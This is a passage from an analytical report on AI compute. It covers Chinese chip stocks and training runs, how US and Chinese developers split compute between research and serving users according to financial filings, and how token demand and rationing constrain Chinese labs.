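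Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950. Cunningham infers that they were 910Bs or something similar and estimates that the training run took 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. A 910B is equivalent to 0.34 H100s by ChinaTalk's figures. At 30% utilisation with no interruptions, the run would have taken 1.2 million chip-days, so Cunningham's estimate implies that the cluster made progress about 70% of the time. That is near the top of the 40–75% he considers possible. At 40%, the run would have taken 58 days, which is still feasible.

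LongCat is therefore better evidence than V4 that a Chinese company can pre-train a very large model on Chinese chips. Meituan says it never had to restart the run from an earlier saved version, but it has not published the utilisation or the failure rate, and nobody has verified its account. The 50,000 chips would amount to only about 17,000 H100e. Independent tests rank LongCat near smaller American models such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so LongCat does not show that Ascends can produce a leading model.

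Other Chinese developers still seem to depend on Nvidia. Cunningham thinks that DeepSeek and Moonshot reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a November 2026 Reuters report that Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, had delayed releases because it had lost access to some advanced chips. Tighter American rules on remote access had reduced the supply of chips to rent.

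### Chips that suit inference but not training

ChinaTalk's November estimates imply an upper limit on the share of China's compute that suits training the most advanced models. If every rented chip were suitable, its figures for rented compute (a fifth of the total supply and a third of the supply for such training) would give:

suitable share of the total = 0.20 ÷ 0.33 = about 60%

At least 40% of China's compute would then be unsuitable. The H20s and AMD's similar MI308X account for about 245,000 H100e, or 9% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk counted at the end of 2025. Chips from the smaller Chinese makers account for another 7%. The rest of the unsuitable share is probably mostly Huawei and older Nvidia chips in clusters that are too small. Huawei plans to produce about 379,000 H100e of 950PRs in 2026, which would add to the unsuitable share because Huawei designed that chip for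 processing prompts.

The American stock has few chips this slow at arithmetic, because American companies could always buy the fastest ones. Most of the American chips that can't be used for training are probably in small clusters, for which there is no good estimate. Age rules out fewer chips, because those sold in 2022 and 2023 make up only about 8% of the world total.

The distinction between the two kinds of chip matters less for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it takes up most of the time. Separate copies of the model can work on different problems without constantly exchanging data, so H20s, 950DTs and scattered clusters can all contribute. They can also produce synthetic training data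 and test models.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash shows how much post-training can improve a model. The version released at the end of July 2026 has the same architecture and size as April's preview, but improved through additional post-training. DeepSeek says it substantially outperforms the preview of the larger V4-Pro on several coding and agent tests.

How much capacity DeepSeek's Huawei chips have left for reinforcement learning depends on which model they serve. Cunningham estimates that the 16,000 chips could realistically process 11–17 trillion tokens a day if most requests went to V4-Flash, compared with demand of 3–10 trillion. If all requests went to V4-Pro, capacity would fall to 3.1–4.8 trillion, and there might be none left.

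Some post-training still needs a strong cluster. In reinforcement learning, adjusting the model after each round of attempts requires linked chips that exchange updates. So do supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and further training of the whole model. Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model, so a developer with only H20s and scattered Ascends could keep improving a model it already had, but it would need a large cluster, owned or rented, to pre-train a much larger one.

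## How AI developers divide compute between research and serving: evidence from financial disclosures

Many of the chips that could train a leading model are used instead to recommend videos, choose advertisements and run cloud services, and the companies that build leading models use much of their own compute to serve users. Company accounts and stock-market filings give the best evidence of how developers divide compute between R&D and inference, but they record costs rather than chip-hours, and each company categorizes its costs differently.

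### What share of the world's compute the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five US developers had available at the end of 2025. The table's last column shows each estimate as a share of 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute running worldwide at that date.

| Developer | Median H100e | 90% range | Share of running compute |
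|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |
| Total | 6.15 million | | 38% |

If chips took two quarters to install instead of one, only 12 million H100e would have been running, and the five developers would have had 51% of that compute. That figure is too high, because a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half of the world's compute. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, cloud customers, smaller developers of language models, and AI for images, robotics and biology.

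Google shows how far a developer's compute can fall below its parent company's. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were running. Its parent company's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute served the cloud business in 2025. That half includes business customers' use of Gemini, so Epoch AI counts 35% of it as DeepMind's, along with 57% of the compute that Google used internally:

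DeepMind's share = 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 57% = 46%

Applying this to the 3.4 million gives just under 1.6 million H100e. The 35% and 57% figures are mostly guesses, and Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's share could be between a third and two-thirds.

Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, and Epoch AI assigns roughly half to Meta's AI laboratory. Meta used most of the rest to select posts and advertisements for its social networks. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would support its core business, but this does not show how it divided its AI compute, because some of that spending had nothing to do with AI.

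ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also run large businesses besides building models, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only US developers so far. If China's leading developers used 38% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates the country has, together they would have about 1.1 million, slightly less than Anthropic alone. Nobody has measured the real share, and it could be well above or below 38%.

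Compute can also move from one developer to another without changing any country's total. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 for $15 billion a year. Until then, Epoch AI had counted all of that compute as SpaceXAI's.

### How Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. Epoch AI is 90% confident that this figure is IT power, which excludes cooling. Including the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,453 watts. A GB200, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia sells in large rack systems, needs about 2,090 watts and provides 2.53 H100e.

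OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched what Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay for installation. By the end of 2025 that meant about 1.48 H100-class chips for every Blackwell:

(1.48 × 1 + 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090) watts = about 945 H100e per megawatt

1,900 megawatts × 945 = about 1.8 million H100e

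Epoch AI's full model gives a slightly lower median of 1.74 million H100e, partly because OpenAI also had some older A100s, which do less arithmetic per watt. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, the result would be just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check on estimates of its compute. It reportedly rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly, it was running at about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI used rental prices to convert its own estimate of that rate into chips and got 1.64 million H100e (range 1.14 million to 2.41 million). Renting 1.64 million H100e for $24 billion a year works out to about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

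The two methods' estimates differ by only 6% for 2025. This close match may be partly luck, because for the end of 2024 the spending method gives 506,000 H100e and the power method gives 384,000. Epoch AI relies on the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly.

The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The 1.4 gigawatts in Epoch AI's model comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of that power, which gives a fleet average of about 865 H100e per megawatt and a total of 1.19 million H100e.

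Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check that was not possible when Epoch AI built the model. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives compute and infrastructure spending of $7.33 billion for 2025, and Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $4.38 billion for the first nine months, so Anthropic spent about $2.95 billion in the last quarter. That would rent an average of about 1 million H100e at $1.30 per H100e-hour, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for Meta's cloud contracts in 2025. At $1.95, Epoch AI's estimate of what Anthropic paid in 2024, it would rent only about 690,000. The accounts are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate only if Anthropic rented its chips cheaply, which is plausible because Trainium chips and TPUs usually cost less than Nvidia's.

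### OpenAI: from mostly research to about half

In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. That is about 74% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill, which leaves $1.8 billion for inference.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute in 2025, half of its total compute spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026), citing internal documents obtained by The Information, reports an adjusted gross margin of 33% on revenue of $13.1 billion that year. The margin is what remains of revenue after the cost of serving users, so serving cost about $8.8 billion, or 54% of the cloud bill. That would leave 46% for R&D.

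The second set comes from OpenAI's accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. The Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, but OpenAI has not filed them publicly. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that R&D cost $19.2 billion, of which OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion. If all of the $10.6 billion bought compute, at least 65% of the cloud bill went to R&D.

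These accounts do not fit the reported cloud bill well. Cost of revenue, the expense of providing the product to customers, was $7.5 billion, and about 81% of it also went to Microsoft. OpenAI's R&D and cost-of-revenue payments to Microsoft together came to about $16.7 billion, more than the reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, even though OpenAI also rented chips from Oracle and CoreWeave. Either some of the money paid to Microsoft was not for compute, or the reported bill is too low. An even split between R&D and serving is a reasonable central estimate for 2025, but R&D's share could have been nearly two-thirds.

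Inference grew quickly in both sets of figures. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's inference cost quadrupled in 2025, partly because demand exceeded forecasts and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice. In the leaked accounts, cost of revenue grew 2.8-fold.

In testimony, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put its expected compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, but there is no measured split between research and serving for that year. In early 2026, OpenAI projected that training and running models would cost $665 billion through 2030, with nearly $440 billion, or 66%, going to training. If the projections hold, R&D's share would recover from its 2025 level. They may already be out of date, since The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on track to use up about 80% more cash in 2026 than it had forecast.

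### Anthropic: a rising share for research

Anthropic's figures are more reliable because they come from the prospectus it published in October 2026 for its planned stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Total compute spending rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion, and the cost of serving paying customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. Serving them therefore took at most 44% of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026, although revenue had grown 14-fold.

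Some compute also went to serving free users of Claude, Anthropic's model. Tom's Hardware estimates that this cost at most $119 million in the first half of 2025 and $640 million in the first half of 2026. The remainder, at least 51% in the first period and 66% in the second, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

Anthropic's R&D compute spending grew about fivefold in a year, while its customer business was also expanding very fast. The share for serving was low even though customer demand, according to Anthropic, consistently exceeded the compute available. The company treats its compute as a single pool for all work and does not disclose how it decides the split between research and serving.

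Epoch AI used earlier press reports to work out a similar split for Anthropic in 2025 as a whole, with $4.1 billion (60%) spent on R&D compute and $2.7 billion (40%) on inference. The $6.8 billion total is 7% below the figure Anthropic later published.

### Two Chinese developers that have published accounts

MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI) listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of its listing documents. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on inference in the first half of 2025. R&D received 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Z.ai's.

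MiniMax and Z.ai had little revenue over the same periods, $53 million and $27 million respectively. A company with few paying customers that is still building its models will naturally spend most of its compute on R&D. Such high shares would be surprising at a company that serves hundreds of millions of people.

MiniMax and Z.ai also spent far less on R&D compute than OpenAI, whose 2025 spending was more than 40 times MiniMax's annual rate and more than 20 times Z.ai's. At prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, MiniMax's R&D spending would pay for about 7,000 to 14,000 H100-class chips running continuously, and Z.ai's for about 14,000 to 28,000. Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e, nearly seven times the 128,000 H100e that ChinaTalk's demand model assigned to all training in China.

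| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Epoch AI, press reports |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | Epoch AI, press reports |
| OpenAI | To 2030 (projection) | nearly $440 billion | about $225 billion | 66% | The Decoder, internal documents |
| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02–1.14 billion | at least 51% | Tom's Hardware, prospectus |
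| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38–3.02 billion | at least 66% | Tom's Hardware, prospectus |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Epoch AI, listing documents |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Epoch AI, listing documents |

The table has no figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek. Epoch AI's spending breakdown covers only developers with enough data, and MiniMax and Z.ai are the only Chinese companies in it. The evidence therefore leaves out the Chinese developers that serve the most users and so probably spend the most on inference, and the figures from MiniMax and Z.ai are a poor substitute for theirs.

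### Why the accounts are hard to compare

Cost of revenue usually leaves out some inference. Anthropic also records compute costs under sales and marketing, presumably because it treats free access to Claude as a way to win customers. Including Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for free access raises inference from 27% to 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

The same choice could matter much more at OpenAI, which says that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million pay. Its sales and marketing expenses rose from $1.1 billion in 2024 to $5.7 billion in 2025, but the published figures do not show how much of this was compute for free users. OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue could therefore leave out a large part of its inference spending.

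Inference that cloud companies run is another source of error. Businesses can buy access to OpenAI's models from Microsoft and to Anthropic's from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of Microsoft's revenue from these sales and did not pay for the chips. Anthropic records the full revenue, pays for the chips, and counts the cloud companies' share as an expense.

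As a result, Epoch AI includes this inference in its estimate for Anthropic, where it made up roughly 10% of compute in 2025, but leaves it out for OpenAI. Microsoft's chips for OpenAI's models may have added as much as 25% to OpenAI's own compute. Those chips ran only inference, so adding the full 25% would lower R&D's share of OpenAI's 2025 compute from 50% to 40%.

The accounts of developers that publish their models' parameters cover even less of the inference run on those models, because anyone can run them on their own chips or buy access from another company. Sacra notes that American companies such as Fireworks sell access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Z.ai also publishes its leading models, so its $9 million is a poor measure of how much compute people use to run them.

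R&D spending includes a lot of inference. Anthropic's R&D figure covers its staff's own use of Claude, and much of any developer's reinforcement learning is also inference. Because the accounts separate work for customers from work for the company itself, we cannot tell from them how much compute a developer used for training in the narrow sense, or how much of its R&D could run on chips suited only to inference.

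The same amount of money can also buy different amounts of compute. Anthropic's compute bill was $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 78% more than in the second. But The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that $5 billion of it went to short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. If short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour as long-term capacity, and Anthropic bought none of it in the second quarter, its compute grew by only about a third.

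Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's compute may cost less than $1 per H100e-hour. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category of expenses that is mainly shared AI research. From this, Epoch AI tentatively infers that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for R&D, possibly more than OpenAI. That would be nearly two-thirds of DeepMind's estimated compute, but the evidence is weak because the expenses also include salaries, data and legal costs.

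Compute spending also depends on prices, which change over time. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that this spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance, both companies' compute will grow faster than their spending, unless the higher cost of short-term contracts offsets the savings.

### How little of R&D compute goes to the final training run

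Final training runs usually use a small part of R&D compute, and some of the rest goes to models that developers never release. Epoch AI estimated the cost of three companies' final runs and compared it with each company's R&D compute spending. To allow for the delay between training and release, it matched a year of spending with the models released in the year beginning one quarter later.

For MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI started from the number of operations in each run and converted it to money:

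cost of a run = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800, at 25% of peak speed and $2 per chip-hour, would take about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million. Epoch AI considers 15–35% of peak speed plausible for pre-training, and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour a plausible price. Within those ranges, the run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

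| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs, share of R&D | Final runs, share of all compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about 7% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about 18% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about 12% |

The last column is the final runs' share multiplied by each company's R&D share. The product is approximate for the two Chinese companies because the shares cover different periods.

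MiniMax's 22.6% is the least certain of the three because a large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Epoch AI estimates at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%.

Epoch AI also gives conflicting figures for MiniMax's R&D spending. It uses $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, but its spending breakdown gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent at the same rate in the previous quarter, the twelve-month total would be about $189 million and the final runs' share about 17%.

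The cost of reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes in its main text that chips reach 5–20% of peak speed during reinforcement learning, but assumes 1–10% in its appendix. Lower speeds would make the final training runs more expensive and raise their share of R&D spending. Even so, for final runs to take up most of R&D spending, they would have to cost more than twice Epoch AI's estimate at MiniMax, more than four times at Z.ai and more than five times at OpenAI.

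Final training runs take up a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because engineers keep the chips busy during a final run, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If a final run took 10% of R&D spending and used its chips twice as efficiently as the other work, it would account for about 18% of the operations.

The largest training run that Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had the equivalent of about 248,000 H100s for frontier AI work at the end of 2024, so the run used about 13% of that compute while it lasted.

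Published figures for training compute therefore understate the compute used to develop a model. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million H800-hours for V3 covers the training run but not the earlier experiments. A company that copies a proven method can avoid many of those experiments, so trailing developers should be able to put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. However, the share Z.ai puts into final runs is close to OpenAI's, and Epoch AI considers three companies too few to establish a pattern.

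## How serving users reduces what is left for model development

A common argument is that Chinese developers have much less compute left for building new models because they must serve hundreds of millions of people from a smaller stock of chips than American developers have. The arithmetic supports this only if serving takes a larger share of the stock in China than in the United States. The Chinese companies with the most users matter most for this argument, but they don't publish how they split their compute between research and serving.

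### What is left after serving

A chip that is answering a user cannot train a model at the same moment. The compute left for R&D is therefore:

R&D compute = usable stock − (average serving load ÷ serving utilisation)

The serving load is the number of chips that would be needed if they ran around the clock, the measure ChinaTalk uses in its estimate of demand. If the load is 440,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and serving chips are busy 55% of the time, as ChinaTalk assumes, serving requires 800,000 H100e.

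The table uses invented numbers, 15 million H100e for the United States and 2 million for China, to show how serving users affects the gap between them.

| Compute that serving ties up | Left for R&D, United States | Left for R&D, China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 million | 2.0 million | 7.5 to 1 |
| 0.8 million in each country | 14.2 million | 1.2 million | about 12 to 1 |
| 1.6 million in each country | 13.4 million | 0.4 million | about 33 to 1 |
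| 40% of each country's stock | 9.0 million | 1.2 million | 7.5 to 1 |

Serving that ties up 0.8 million H100e takes 5% of the larger stock and 40% of the smaller one. If it takes 40% of both, the gap does not change. In general:

R&D gap = stock gap × (1 − US serving share) ÷ (1 − Chinese serving share)

If serving took 50% of American compute and 40% of Chinese compute, the gap in R&D compute would narrow to 6.25 to 1. The result is very sensitive to China's serving share when that share is high. An increase from 80% to 85% would cut China's R&D compute by a quarter.

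The formula treats idle serving chips as lost to research, which is too pessimistic. DeepSeek moves some of its servers to research at night, and other companies can do the same. In the example with 0.8 million H100e in each country, about 0.36 million are idle on average. If developers used half of that idle compute for research, the gap in research compute would be about 10 to 1 instead of 12 to 1. If they used all of it, the gap would be about 9 to 1.

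Even half is probably optimistic. Some of the idle time in ChinaTalk's 55% falls during the day, when research can use little of it, and recommendation systems are nearly as busy overnight as they are during the day. Night capacity suits small experiments and the practice attempts of reinforcement learning, because engineers can stop them in the morning, but a final training run needs the same chips for weeks.

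### Users are a poor guide to the load

China's official count is that 602 million people had used generative AI by December 2025. OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, and it served them with part of a fleet of about 1.7 million H100e. If the number of users determined how much compute was left for research, OpenAI would be more constrained than any Chinese developer.

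The number of users is a poor guide to the cost of serving them, as two products from the Chinese technology company Tencent show. Xiaowei, an assistant inside the messaging app WeChat, has 30 million daily users. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that opening it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users would cost less per quarter than Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao had cost early in the year, according to the Chinese commentator 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*. Xiaowei would cost less because it runs on a small model.

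WorkBuddy, Tencent's AI agent for office work, has just over 10 million daily users. They consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). That is about 10 million tokens per user, 10,000 times what ChinaTalk assumes for a casual chatbot user. A developer could therefore lose a large part of its compute to a few million agent users, even if hundreds of millions of casual users had little effect on its research.

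Token counts are a better guide to compute use than user counts, but they can still mislead. In June 2026 a Chinese publisher of online fiction and short dramas claimed that video and short-drama production accounted for 55% of the tokens used in China, and commentators took this to mean that half of the country's compute went to entertainment. A spokesman for ByteDance's Doubao models replied in October that only about 10% of ByteDance's compute went to training and running video models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包发言人指“一半算力用于视频和短剧”不实* (2026). The 55% figure covers all of China and the 10% figure covers only ByteDance, but ByteDance dominates AI video in China. The spokesman did not say how the company used the other 90%.

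### Token volumes and who carries them

The largest companies now process more than 100 trillion tokens a day each.

| Count | Date | Tokens a day | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June 2026 | 180 trillion | All use of its Doubao models |
| Google | May 2026 | about 104 trillion | All Google platforms, probably input and output |
| WorkBuddy | November 2026 | over 100 trillion | One Tencent product, which also runs other companies' models |
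| China | June 2026 | about 500 trillion | Estimate from a state research institute |
| World | Spring 2026 | about 430 trillion | Outside estimate for all providers |

ByteDance's total comes from 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), which reports that it grew more than tenfold in a year. The figures for Google and the world come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which took the world figure from the research group Exponential View. Both are converted here from tokens per second. The Chinese total is larger than the world total because it is more recent and the two counts use different methods.

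Alibaba's cloud business handled 28% of the 1,944 trillion tokens that customers bought from China's public clouds in 2025, according to 世界新聞網's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* (2026). That averages only 1.5 trillion a day, but the figure leaves out Alibaba's own products and predates the growth of 2026. ByteDance's cloud business had 49.5% of the same market.

China reported 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, about a third of the world estimate. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese firms could use only about 14% of the world's compute. If the two token counts are comparable, China processes more than twice as many tokens per unit of compute as the world average. That could mean serving takes up an unusually large share of Chinese compute, or that the typical Chinese token comes from a smaller model that needs less compute to run. Both are probably true to some extent.

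Developers do not have to serve all of these tokens themselves, because other companies run China's open-weight models (those with published parameters). American businesses have turned to these models because the leading closed ones are expensive, and cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

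OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to companies that host AI models. In the last full week of November, the Chinese models among its nine most used processed 166 trillion tokens and the American ones 14 trillion, according to 經濟通's *中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%* (2026). DeepSeek's two models on that list handled about 16 trillion tokens a day. In the summer, Cunningham put OpenRouter's traffic to DeepSeek's three leading models at 1.1 trillion a day.

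Hosting by other companies relieves developers less than it seems to. The Chinese models on the OpenRouter list together processed 24 trillion tokens a day, about 5% of the Chinese total in June, and some of those requests went back to the developers' own servers. Much of the other hosting happens inside China. According to Lau, for example, WorkBuddy has become the largest customer of nearly all of China's open-weight models. When Tencent runs a DeepSeek model on its own chips, DeepSeek has more compute left for research, but China as a whole does not.

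### Demand is growing faster than capacity

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model. It modelled how quickly the chips do arithmetic and read memory, then adjusted the result to fit 111 published test runs. The estimate depends mostly on the length of each request. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is more typical of long agent tasks, they could produce only 500 million.

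That capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, while token counts at Google and across all providers have been growing about tenfold. Token counts in China are growing at least as fast. IT之家's *报告称 2026 年国内大模型均价翻倍，每秒吞吐量也翻倍* (2026) reports a nearly fourfold rise between December 2025 and June 2026. If demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, a service that used 20% of a company's chips would need 59% a year later and more than all of them after about 18 months.

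Epoch AI warns that this comparison is uncertain. Its capacity estimate assumes one large model, but much of the growth in tokens may come from small models that need far fewer chips. People also find new uses for models as they become cheaper, so better efficiency does not necessarily reduce the total load.

China's industry ministry reported about 2.2 million H100e inside the country in June 2026, and rented compute brings the total to roughly 3 million. The table gives a rough estimate of the share of this stock that serving 500 trillion tokens a day would use, which depends heavily on efficiency. It assumes that serving chips are busy 55% of the time.

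| Tokens per H100e-hour | Average load, H100e | Tied up in serving, H100e | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8 million (DeepSeek, February 2025) | 1.2 million | 2.1 million | 71% |
| 35.6 million (twice that rate) | 590,000 | 1.1 million | 35% |
| 71.2 million (four times that rate) | 290,000 | 530,000 | 18% |

For comparison, serving accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 and about a third of Anthropic's in early 2026. If 40% is typical of American developers, Chinese services would have to average fewer than about 32 million tokens per chip-hour for serving to widen the gap between the two countries. That is a little under twice DeepSeek's early rate. Efficiency has improved since then, but few companies were as efficient as DeepSeek at the time. The table also leaves out recommendation and surveillance systems, which use compute without producing many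 tokens.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state institute that also produced the 500 trillion figure, forecasts that inference will make up 70.5% of China's AI computing load in 2026. If all of that inference served users, and the American share were 50%, the gap in compute left for model development would be 1.7 times the gap in total stock. However, the forecast includes the large amount of inference that developers run for their own research, so the share that goes to serving users must be lower.

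### Signs of shortage in China

Token counts cannot settle the question, so statements by Chinese developers matter more. The most direct came from Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, who said at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that "just fulfilling delivery requirements already consumes the vast majority of our compute" (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). He said that OpenAI and other American companies, by contrast, put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research.

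Lin also guessed that total American compute was 10 to 100 times China's, well above the 5-fold to 8-fold gap estimated from chip counts. The low end of his range would be closer to the gap in research compute. If serving took 80% of Chinese developers' compute and 50% of American developers', a 7.5-fold gap in total compute would become a 19-fold gap in R&D compute. Lin was describing his own team, gave no measurements, and may have counted work for Alibaba's cloud customers as "delivery". Still, he had first-hand knowledge of one of China's largest developers.

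Tencent had made a different choice in November 2025. Lau said that when AI chips were scarce the company put its own use ahead of renting them out, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise have grown faster, according to DealStreetAsia's *China's Tencent says chip shortage curbs cloud growth despite strong Q3 results*. A year later Tencent was giving more compute to customers who rent chips or pay to use models, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. Serving outside customers does not automatically take chips away from research, because managers decide how to divide them.

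Smaller developers have had to turn users away or charge them more:

- Moonshot AI stopped accepting new users after it released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, because it lacked the compute to serve them, according to Zhang Beibei's *没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？* (2026).
- DeepSeek had raised the price of V4-Pro by September, which Zhang attributes to a shortage of high-end chips.
- On 15 November DeepSeek's users began to run into limits on its free chat service, 财新网's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) reports. DeepSeek blamed insufficient compute, shortened the longest message it accepts and stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for more than seven days, according to HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性 中國AI大模型迎至暗時刻？*.

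CAICT's average price for Chinese models rose from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, after two years of price cuts. Rising prices and fast-growing use suggest that demand grew faster than supply, although some of the price increase may reflect larger and more capable models.

Rationing is evidence of a shortage, but the shortage doesn't necessarily hurt research. A company that limits its free users reduces its serving load, which leaves more chips for training. DeepSeek has not said whether that was its purpose.

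Researchers at Chinese companies report that experiments are waiting for chips. In Li Zhaofeng's *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* (2026), a collection of interviews from November, a researcher at an independent developer says that getting one or two servers for an experiment can take half a day. He says his company could still pool all its compute to train one model, but it could not run several attempts in parallel, so a failed run would delay the whole schedule. Final training runs use only a small part of R&D compute, so a developer that loses chips can protect its main run and still lose most of its chances to test ideas.

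Researchers at larger companies were better off. One could use more than a thousand chips at peak times but thought that even ten times as many might not be enough for large experiments. Two others said their teams had enough for now, though one had noticed fewer Blackwell chips lately. None of the four is quoted as blaming the shortage on serving users.

### Separate chips for serving and training

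Some recent delays have more to do with US chip restrictions than with serving users. Tencent said on 18 November that its next Hunyuan model would probably take longer to arrive because of the new American rule on remote access to chips. Its cloud revenue would not suffer much because its models can now serve customers on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. Zhipu AI's delays had a similar cause. The founder of an education company said the rule barely affected firms that build products on existing models because few of them train their own, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

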